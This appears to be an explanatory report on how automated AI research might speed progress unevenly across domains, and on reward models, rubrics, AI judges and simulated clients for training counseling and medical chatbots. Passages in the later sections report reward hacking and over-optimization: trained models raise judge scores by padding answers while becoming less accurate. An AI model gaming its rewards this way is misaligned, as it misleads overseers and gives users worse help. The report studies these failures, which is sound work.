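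Researchers disagree about how much this weakness slows AI progress. Anthropic argues that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the leading companies' work depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known score. If Anthropic is right, agents that would fail as independent scientists could still speed up AI progress a great deal.

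### A checkable task that agents often fail

In November 2026 OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, with new estimates of how often agents complete its researchers' tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

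These are real tasks from OpenAI's researchers, which makes them more persuasive than a benchmark but harder to score. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. If the messiest tasks were the hardest to judge, the figures mostly describe the cleaner ones. The report also shows that, over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

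The November figures also vary by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

This seems to be the opposite of what we would expect from the theory. Serving code is largely checkable, because a test can confirm that a new version gives the same answers as the old one and a timer can measure its speed. Working on it seems similar to the exercise in which Claude made a program 52 times as fast. An agent watching a training run has no such test and must decide from charts and logs whether something odd is worth a researcher's attention.

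Differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. If four in five training runs are healthy, an agent that reports every run as healthy will be right 80% of the time, so 79% is hard to judge without knowing how often the training runs had problems. An agent writing serving code may fail because of one wrong line among hundreds.

In Wei's terms, serving code has an objective standard of success, but it may also be slow to check and hard to check at scale. A company's serving system runs on many machines at once, and some faults appear only under heavy traffic. An agent can rerun Anthropic's small training program repeatedly, but it cannot easily recreate a busy day for a product with a billion users.

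Even so, the October figure is evidence against the view that AI is already good at whatever a machine can check. It is weaker evidence against the claim that checkable tasks improve fastest, because that depends on how much the success rate has changed. If agents succeeded at 5% of serving-code tasks in March, then 25% in October would be rapid progress, but a March rate of 24% would count against the claim. Neither the October figure alone nor a ranking of application domains by current AI performance shows how fast AI is improving.

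Researchers evidently find agents useful even when they often fail. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, although the company says people are "still central" to developing AI. An agent that fails three times in four can still be worth using if the researcher can quickly spot and discard the failures.

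### How much faster is AI research overall?

Companies have often tried to answer this by asking their staff. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) found a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report unconvincing, partly because METR had earlier found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

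For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The main result, as summarized in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

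The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability. These measures mostly cover well-defined tasks in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warned that tasks whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. A doubling on these measures could therefore come with much slower progress on other tasks.

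If the doubling is real, each researcher must be working far more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves partly because companies train models with more computing power and partly because researchers find ways to use that power more efficiently. Suppose each source had contributed 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. To reach 4 units without faster growth in computing power, researchers must contribute 3, which means finding improvements three times as fast.

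But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter about equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor. She allows for discovery being two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much labor. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, keeping up the faster pace takes even more labor, and her rough final estimate is ten times as much. Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

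A tenfold speedup would be evidence about which parts of research AI has taken over. If researchers used to spend 20% of their time choosing directions and judging results, and AI made everything else instantaneous, they could work at most five times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, those activities must have taken no more than 10% of their time, or AI must be speeding them up as well. In its essay, Anthropic supposes that direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work. If the share is larger, either Cotra's estimate is too high or AI already helps with research judgment more than the two rejected papers suggest.

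## Would automated research lift every domain or only some?

Faster AI research would help both a company that sells a coding agent and one that sells a counseling chatbot, but probably not equally. The difference depends on what the automated researchers work on, and on whether a model that improves at one kind of task also improves at others.

### Four routes from research to products

Automated researchers could make it more efficient to train the general models that most AI products, including counseling chatbots, run on. Developers first train these models to predict a huge amount of text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an early language model. A model that is better at predicting text should be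 better at predicting both a working program and a kind reply, so in principle more efficient training favors neither coding tools nor counseling chatbots.

In practice, automated research may favor the coding agent a little. Researchers keep the changes that raise scores on their tests, and tests that a machine can grade are the quickest to run. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, such as doing well on benchmarks of AI research, from the "broad" ones that most paid work requires, and they consider the possibility that progress speeds up only on the narrow ones.

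Automated researchers could also build RL environments (simulated tasks with a way to score the result) far more cheaply than people do. This strongly favors domains where results can be checked. Agents already turn old bug fixes into practice tasks, and they could just as easily build a mock accounting program and check whether the books balance. They could also build simulated clients, but they couldn't score the sessions reliably. Toner adds that practice against an automatic grader can take a model far past human level, as it did in the board game Go, whereas learning to predict human text mostly reproduces what people already do.

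Better grading of open-ended work would help counseling the most. If automated researchers could predict from a transcript which clients will recover, a developer could train an AI counselor on thousands of simulated sessions. Coding would gain less because it already has tests, although a good grader of code readability would help too.

The last route is faster product engineering. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says the true productivity gain is almost certainly smaller. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years.

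Counseling apps have bugs too, and one that reliably remembers last week's session is more useful even if the underlying model hasn't improved. Fixing such problems therefore mostly helps domains where the model is already good enough but the product around it is not. More users also provide more feedback to train on. Toner suggested a button for marking whether an agent had succeeded, which would work well for booking a flight but poorly for a counseling session.

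### An illustration with two kinds of progress

A simple model shows why it matters which route speeds up. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a domain's rate of progress is

$$\text{rate} = a \times \text{general progress} + b \times \text{domain-specific progress}$$

where *a* is how much the domain benefits from general improvements, such as more efficient training, and *b* is how much it benefits from work aimed at particular domains, such as building RL environments. Let coding have *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and let counseling have *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.1, because it is hard to build useful practice tasks for it. Both kinds of progress start at 1.

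| Scenario | Coding | Counseling | Coding's rate divided by counseling's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before automation | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Domain-specific progress triples | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| General progress triples | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Coding improves twice as fast in both cases, so someone who watched only coding agents could not tell which had happened. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before is therefore hard to interpret, because the rate of improvement in counseling could have barely changed or nearly tripled.

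The relative gap widens when domain-specific progress speeds up more than general progress, and narrows when the reverse is true. Coding's absolute lead grows in both cases, from 1.2 units a year to 3.0 in the first and 1.8 in the second. Better grading would instead raise counseling's *b*. If *b* rose from 0.1 to 0.5 while domain-specific progress tripled, counseling would reach 2.2 units a year, as fast as if general progress had tripled.

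Counseling's *a* matters even more. If it were 0.2 instead of 0.7, tripling general progress would only raise counseling's rate from 0.3 to 0.7, still below the table's pre-automation rate of 0.8. In the model, the two kinds of progress are also separate, although training on code might make an AI system better at other things. Researchers have tested this by training AI systems on one kind of task and evaluating them on others.

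### Does practice on mathematics help with anything else?

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that later work builds on. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, only on mathematics. One version learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, and the other learned by RLVR.

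RLVR raised the model's score on a programming test from 29.7 to 40.6, while imitation lowered it to 21.9. On a test of following instructions, the RLVR version stayed about level (69.2 before, 70.0 after), but the version trained by imitation fell to 42.3. The researchers found that RLVR changed the model's word choices much less than imitation did, which may be why the RLVR version forgot less. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that a model kept its other skills better under reinforcement learning than under imitation, but that its gains outside mathematics were limited.

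These results offered hope that practice on checkable tasks would improve everything. But the tests outside mathematics also had right or wrong answers, so they could not show whether a model had become a better listener.

The results also depend on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 on one set of mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not improve everything else.

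To find out why, Cheng and colleagues had the Qwen model answer 240 questions 16 times each, before and after training, and counted the different strategies it used. The average fell from 3.24 strategies per question to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model tried three approaches across its 16 answers, and the trained model used the same one every time. Only 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model hadn't used on that question.

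So training mostly made the model favor some of the strategies it already had. This helps on a new task if those strategies suit the task, and hurts if the task needs one that training has discouraged. It could help or hurt in counseling. A habit of checking its assumptions might make the model more useful to the man who cannot sleep, but a habit of pressing on toward a final answer might not.

Transfer between two domains can be lopsided even when answers in both can be checked. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several answers. Practice on mathematics made them better at picking code, but practice on code helped little with mathematics. If that holds more widely, automated research may lift other domains less than code, because code is what automated researchers can most easily turn into practice tasks.

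In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment closest to the question about counseling. They trained a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts at a time and changed only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. In one run, the model practiced competition mathematics and a verifier checked its answers. In another, it practiced open-ended conversation and a reward model scored its replies.

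| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Practice on mathematics made the model better at conversation. It produced 45% of the gain from direct practice on conversation as measured by AlpacaEval 2, and 71% as measured by a second conversation test, Arena-Hard. These percentages are the closest this research comes to measuring *a*, and they suggest it is well above zero.

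These results probably overstate the transfer, though. The model had been trained on little besides text prediction, so part of its jump from 4.3 may come from learning to give a proper answer at all, and today's products are well past that stage. Yin and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier model that had practiced on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, and it scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. More practice of this kind seems to have stopped helping with conversation, yet it is the kind that automated researchers can supply most easily.

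By contrast, the conversation score kept rising with more conversation training, from 34.8 after 1,000 prompts to 46.4 after 3,000 and 61.2 after 5,000, although the larger sets also came with more training steps. When the researchers then trained the best conversation model on mathematics, its conversation score fell to 52.2.

More surprisingly, the model that practiced only conversation nearly matched the other at mathematics and programming, though it was never trained against an answer key. Transfer may therefore be stronger from open-ended work to checkable work than the other way around. But the model trained with a verifier did better on the hardest problems, with 14.3% correct on AIME against 11.7%. The runs were also very short, at 60 rounds of training. Given DeepSeek's trouble with reward models in longer runs, the results might not be as close at the scale the leading companies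 use.

An AI judge graded the conversations. A second AI judge gave much lower scores but also rated the conversation-trained model higher, 21.9 to 8.9. Neither judge's scores measure whether a reply would help anyone. The experiment is good evidence that general chat quality depends on what a model is trained to do, but only indirect evidence about counseling.

In released models, too, reasoning has helped much less with writing than with math. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that reason at length before answering with similar models that don't. For one pair of Qwen models, reasoning raised the score on the 2025 AIME, a math competition, from 24.6 to 73.9, but raised the score on a writing benchmark only from 78.2 to 79.1. Across three pairs, writing scores rose by between 0.3% and 1.2%.

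Toner had hoped that habits such as noticing a mistake and backtracking would be useful almost anywhere. But Liu and colleagues found plenty of checking and backtracking in the models' reasoning on mathematics problems and very little on writing tasks, where the models mostly made plans.

Fairly little extra training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a writing benchmark from 71.8 to 83.8. Researchers had AI models draft, criticize and revise pieces of writing, and turned the results into 3,000 examples of a writer catching its own mistakes. They trained the model on these examples and on another 5,000 prompts, with rewards from an AI judge.

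This fits Toner's guess that gains would spread well enough for developers to cover the remaining domains with modest sets of examples. It also supports the view that automated research can help everywhere, because AI produced the examples and could produce similar sets for other kinds of work. Extending this to counseling depends on whether an AI judge can recognize good counseling, which is much harder than spotting repetition or a wrong citation in an essay.

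### Do all the scores rise together?

People who expect automated research to lift every domain can also point to released models' benchmark scores. A model that beats its rivals at programming usually beats them at other tasks too. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

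In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability explained this. Factor analysis, which grew out of his work, estimates how much of the variation in a set of scores a few hidden factors could account for.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 versions of leading models on 12 benchmarks covering academic knowledge, scientific coding, paid professional work and tool use. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. The four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work did not form a separate factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models, but its scores came from the same leaderboard, so this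 is closer to a repeat than to independent confirmation.

A common factor can appear without any common ability. Among children of different ages, taller children know more words because older children are both taller and better read. Similarly, newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, whatever the reasons. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, but 96 versions are too few to estimate the adjustment's effect precisely. It could be anything from a small rise to a fall of more than 30 points.

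Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for a common factor, even a real one. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and scores rise together because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one. Automated research would lift every domain in the deep world. In the contingent world, it would lift only the domains that somebody chose to work on and knew how to train.

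Epoch AI found what it considers weak evidence for the contingent world, in which a model's performance does not all come from one underlying ability. After the general factor, the next pattern in the scores set Anthropic's Claude models apart, with strong results on agentic tasks and weaker ones on vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy investment in RL environments for particular industries may be stronger evidence. Developers would have less reason to pay for these environments if one underlying ability determined performance on every task.

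The common factor may also have weakened since reasoning models arrived. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. We would expect this drop if RLVR improved some skills much more than others. But the first group contained eight models and the second only four, so a single unusual model could have produced the change.

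A more basic problem is that these studies cannot settle whether checkable domains pull ahead, because factor analysis puts all benchmarks on a common scale before comparing them, which removes the size of the gains. In the two-term illustration, coding improves by 2.0 units every year and counseling by 0.8. The two scores would be perfectly correlated and a single factor would explain all the variation, even though coding improves two and a half times as fast. Zhu's 12 benchmarks also include nothing that resembles counseling.

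Anthropic says that even the "squishier" capabilities have followed the same upward curve. This bears more directly on the question because it is about rates of improvement, but the evidence comes from Anthropic's own coding and AI research. To measure success on open-ended tasks, Anthropic had a Claude model judge whether each session achieved what the user wanted without corrections. For code quality, it relied on its staff's opinions. Many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026, though not all agreed.

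This is decent evidence that progress extends beyond passing tests, since writing readable code and handling a vague request well both take judgment. But it provides little evidence about work outside software, where Anthropic has neither millions of sessions to score nor expert staff using the product all day. The phrase "every capability we can measure" also excludes capabilities that are hard to measure, which are the ones in dispute.

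Anthropic also suggests, more broadly, that research judgment may improve as other AI skills have. AI systems used to be bad at explaining why a joke is funny or working out what another person believes, and then became good at both. Those two skills are close to what a counselor needs, and models acquired them without anybody building a verifier for humor. But a product meant to help people over months needs more than these skills.

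### Could fast progress make the order irrelevant?

If progress were fast enough, the order in which domains improve could stop mattering, even if coding stayed ahead. Suppose coding and counseling each have to advance 4 units to reach a useful standard. At the starting rates in the illustration, coding takes two years and counseling takes five, so they arrive three years apart. If both advanced ten times as fast, coding would take about ten weeks and counseling six months. Coding would still arrive first, but most people would experience the two changes as happening at once.

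This compression happens only if general progress speeds up. If domain-specific progress alone became ten times as fast, coding would take between four and five months, but counseling would still take more than two years.

The case for expecting such speeds is that better AI systems do better AI research, which produces still better systems. The main force against this feedback loop is that ideas get harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the balance between the two with a number, *r*. Progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

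If *r* stayed in that range after AI took over all AI research, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the research group Forethought estimated a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

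AI has not reached that point. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself only if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think the figure has been rising. This is compatible with the five-week year that Chan and colleagues forecast, because their forecast describes what would happen after full automation, which nobody has observed.

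The usual objection is that research needs computing power as well as researchers. A million automated researchers with one supercomputer would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this constraint using data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Companies could largely replace computing power with more research labor in one version of their analysis, but not in the other, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The data did not show which version was right.

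Research could still speed up a great deal even if computing power limits it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought note, considers a formula in which computing power does hold research back. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so ten years of progress would take four months. Training also takes time, since a large run can last three months or more, though developers can keep improving a model they have already trained in the meantime.

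For counseling, the need for real-world evidence is a bigger obstacle. Chan and colleagues point out that an AI agent working on AI research can quickly test whether a change helped, while a field such as biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. Counseling is like biology in this respect. If AI made a year of progress every five weeks, an eight-week chatbot trial would span more than a year and a half of progress. By the time the results came in, the developer would have replaced the model several times.

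A more capable model might need less of this evidence. It could learn more from each trial, or from existing transcripts and textbooks, as an experienced counselor learns more from one difficult client than a student does. If so, general progress would improve AI counseling considerably without new trials. The experiments on transfer partly support this. Practice on mathematics improved conversation, but much less than direct practice did.

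The feedback loop also depends on AI being good at AI research, which is largely a matter of code and experiments, so it can keep running even if AI is a poor counselor. Cunningham and colleagues warn that these narrow capabilities could accelerate without the rest of the economy speeding up to match, and Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it does so generally. In that case, fast research would change the domains with checkable results in quick succession, and counseling would lag years behind them, even before counting the time that clinics and regulators take to accept a new tool.

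## Can human judgment be turned into a usable reward?

Reinforcement learning can work without a verifier. GRPO needs a score for each attempt, and the arithmetic is the same whether the score comes from a test suite, a psychiatrist or another AI model. To train an AI counselor, a developer therefore has to turn human judgment into scores that are practical to produce for millions of replies and accurate enough that the higher-scoring reply is usually better.

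### Reward models

The most established method starts by showing people two replies to the same message and asking which is better. Developers then fit a reward model, which reads a reply and gives it a score *r*, so that the scores predict people's choices. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(\text{people prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

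If the scores are equal, we expect people to pick each reply half the time. If A leads by one point, we expect them to pick it 73% of the time, and if it leads by two, 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. The model can then score new replies without further human judgments, and a chatbot can be trained on those scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

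People's choices show which reply they preferred but not why. If they often picked the longer reply because it contained more useful information, the reward model may learn that length itself is good. This does little harm while the chatbot's replies are about as long as the ones people compared. But training keeps favoring whatever scores higher, and after a few thousand steps the chatbot may write replies far longer than any that people saw, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Researchers call it over-optimization when the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. To avoid this, DeepSeek used reward models only briefly, near the end of R1's training.

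### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the single score with a list of criteria that an AI judge can check separately. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had an AI model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, with a good answer as a guide. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a reply meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c* is 1 if the reply meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

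Suppose the man who has slept badly since his divorce writes to a chatbot at three in the morning that he is awake again and keeps thinking he ruined everything. Reply A is eight paragraphs long. It sympathizes, lists ten sleep tips under headings, recommends a doctor, and in the last paragraph asks whether he has thought about harming himself. Reply B is three sentences long. It says this sounds like a lonely hour to be awake, asks whether he has thought about harming himself, and asks what he feels he ruined.

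| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledges his distress | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about thoughts of self-harm | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests something he can do tonight | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Suggests seeing a doctor or therapist | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids diagnosing him | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.74** |

In a group of these two replies, GRPO would give A an advantage of +1 and B −1, so the chatbot would learn to write more like A. But a counselor might well prefer B. The rubric has no criterion for whether a tired, upset man would read the reply to the end and write back, and if he wouldn't, A is of little use to him.

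Someone could add that criterion, but it would be much harder for an AI judge to check than whether the reply mentions a doctor. Rubrics often have this problem because they break a vague judgment into pieces, and the pieces that are easy to check are not always the important ones.

### Judges that reason before they grade

Early AI judges graded a reply immediately. Newer ones first write out an analysis, as a reasoning model does with a mathematics problem. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR^2*, found that a judge agreed more with human experts the more it reasoned. When they made the judge always choose its most likely next word, its grades became more consistent, but its agreement with the experts was more than 15% lower than at high reasoning effort. A judge that grades consistently may therefore just be repeating the same mistakes.

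A judge that reasons has the opposite problem, since it may pass a reply on one reading and fail it on the next. In the medical training that the Tencent researchers studied, more than 40% of the criteria produced unstable grades of this kind. Their remedy is to have the judge grade each criterion five times and estimate how much of the variation reflects real differences between replies. If a share *φ* of the variation in single grades is real, the share in an average of *K* grades is

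$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1 + (K-1)\phi}$$

When *φ* is 0.2, a single grade is 20% signal and an average of five grades is 56% signal. The method drops criteria that are probably less than half signal.

But if the judge wrongly scores a list of tips as good care all five times, the method will classify that criterion as reliable.

### Simulated clients

A judge that reads one reply cannot tell how a conversation would have gone. Developers can instead have an AI play the client, let the chatbot talk to it for several turns, and use the simulated client's reaction as the reward. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave each simulated person a background, a goal and a hidden intention. The simulated person updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply, and the final score, divided by 100, was the chatbot's reward.

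Training raised a small chatbot's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, about the same as GPT-4o's 79.9. But the same AI model played the simulated people in both training and the test, so the chatbot may partly have learned to give replies that this particular model responds well to. When the simulated people wanted ordinary conversation, the chatbot scored 62.1, compared with 80.9 for GPT-4o.

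Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in emotion through explicit steps. These steps make the score traceable, but it is still one model's estimate of how an imaginary person feels. A good emotion score at the end of a conversation is also a doubtful goal for counseling.

Real people are harder to please than AI simulations of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers with airline and retail problems, then gave the same 165 tasks to 31 AI simulators. The simulators cooperated too readily, gave all their information at once and rarely expressed annoyance when the assistant made a mistake. They also rated the service more highly than people did, and GPT-5.1 overestimated the overall score by 18% of the scale. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an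 index of resemblance to real users, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

A counseling client who resists help should be harder to simulate than a customer who wants a refund. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), four counselors graded a simulated client's responses from 0 to 5, and their grades were used as the reward to train it to be more realistic. The counselors agreed closely (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). Psychiatrists who graded AI replies to mental health messages agreed far less, though their agreement was measured differently. Counselors may find it easier to agree on whether a client seems real than on what a chatbot should say to that client. If so, simulated clients could become convincing well before anyone can reliably grade a chatbot's sessions with them.

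### Translation into a language that a computer can check

The most ambitious approach is to remove the need for judgment. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an article from an investment firm, names a startup that is trying to make answers about tax, law and health care checkable in the same way, but gives no results.

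Once someone has written the tax rules for a home-office deduction as precise conditions, a computer can check that a conclusion follows from them, but not whether a spare bedroom that also holds a piano counts as an office. In counseling, a program could confirm that a reply never recommends more than the maximum dose of a sleeping pill. But nobody knows how to write "he felt understood" as a condition, so this method would cover only a small part of counseling.

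### What rubric training has achieved

Rubrics have produced much of the measured progress on open-ended work. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on 3,500 health questions and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model scored 20.4% after imitating expert answers and 23.9% after training on a judge's overall grades from 1 to 10. With AI-written rubrics it scored 35.9%, slightly more than with the physicians' rubrics (34.8%). In the rubric runs, the judge gave each answer a single grade based on the whole rubric, which worked better than adding up scores for the separate criteria.

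The judge, a cheap model called GPT-4o-mini, both supplied the training rewards and scored the results. A later study from the same company, Scale AI, gives reason to worry about using one judge for both. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three stronger AI models check its grades. Early in the medical training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%.

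The model trained this way improved on HealthBench for 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450 while its training reward kept rising. Using a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, largely fixed this. The stronger models then rejected only 15% to 21% of new credits, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score rose until the end of the run. So rubric training can produce real gains, but Gunjal's figures probably include some gains that appear only when GPT-4o-mini is the judge.

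*RAR^2*, from November 2026, has some of the strongest results outside mathematics and code. Filtering out unstable criteria raised the larger model's score, compared with ordinary rubric training, from 69.7 to 74.3 on health questions and from 47.5 to 52.2 on finance and law tasks (38.7 to 41.7 on the hardest ones). On expert-written tasks from five professions, the score rose from 31.0 to 33.8. The gains over the existing method were modest, but they appeared in every domain tested.

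*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. Fields such as medicine, which have plenty of both kinds of question, should therefore benefit more than counseling, which has few questions with definite answers.

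### Do the gains hold when human experts grade?

It is largely unknown whether human judgment can be turned into a usable reward. AI judges produced all the scores in the previous section. There is some reason to trust them, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that their three strong models matched human graders on individual medical and science criteria about as well as human graders match each other. But those criteria only cover whether an answer contains a certain thing, and experts could agree with every tick in the table above and still prefer Reply B.

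The same limit applies to the most encouraging figure in *RAR^2*. Three human experts checked 100 samples from the training on each of two benchmarks, and the filtered grades agreed with them more than 95% of the time, 11 to 26 percentage points more often than unfiltered grades did. This shows that the judge applied the criteria correctly, but not that experts would prefer the answers of a model trained with those criteria.

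Direct tests are small. *ConRub-Med* (2026), another method for training on medical rubrics, included a blind expert study of 17 questions and leaves agreement between its judge and clinicians for future study. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), human raters ranked newly trained systems above a simpler one. But they read 50 conversations in which GPT-5 played the person seeking help, so no distressed person was involved.

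### Higher scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model got worse in some ways even though it was trained with the good judge. The three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the same answers without it. On a seven-point scale, training made answers more complete (by 1.07 points) but less accurate (by 0.85), less relevant (by 1.10) and much less concise (by 2.91).

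Much of this is due to the rubrics. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding something. It is easy to list the facts a good answer contains, but nearly impossible to list every way an answer could mislead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the damage to adding up the points for each item. Suppose a Reply C to the sleepless man does everything on the list except ask about self-harm. It scores 2.9 out of 3.9, or 0.74, the same as Reply B. A reply can therefore miss the most important question and make up the points with sleep tips. The researchers tested this before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

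Training then had the effect one would expect from these numbers. A small model's score on the kind of rubric it trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians had written those criteria to test whether an answer gets the main decision right. The model's answers also became four times as long. When told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

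Cutting the answers by 42% did not bring the second score back, so length was more a symptom than the cause. Grouping related criteria did help. A group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it, and a "failure clause" cancels the group if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. In the sleepless man's case, grouping the first two criteria would lower Reply C to 0.49 and leave B at 0.74. A clause against burying the question about self-harm would also lower A to 0.49, so B would win.

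This raised the small model's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, well short of the untrained model's 54.1. The comparison probably favors the untrained model slightly, because its answers were cautious and left out much of what the longer rubrics required. But two AI judges given no rubric also rated its medical answers above those of the model trained on added-up points. An AI model also did the scoring on the physicians' criteria, so the exact size of the drop after training is uncertain.

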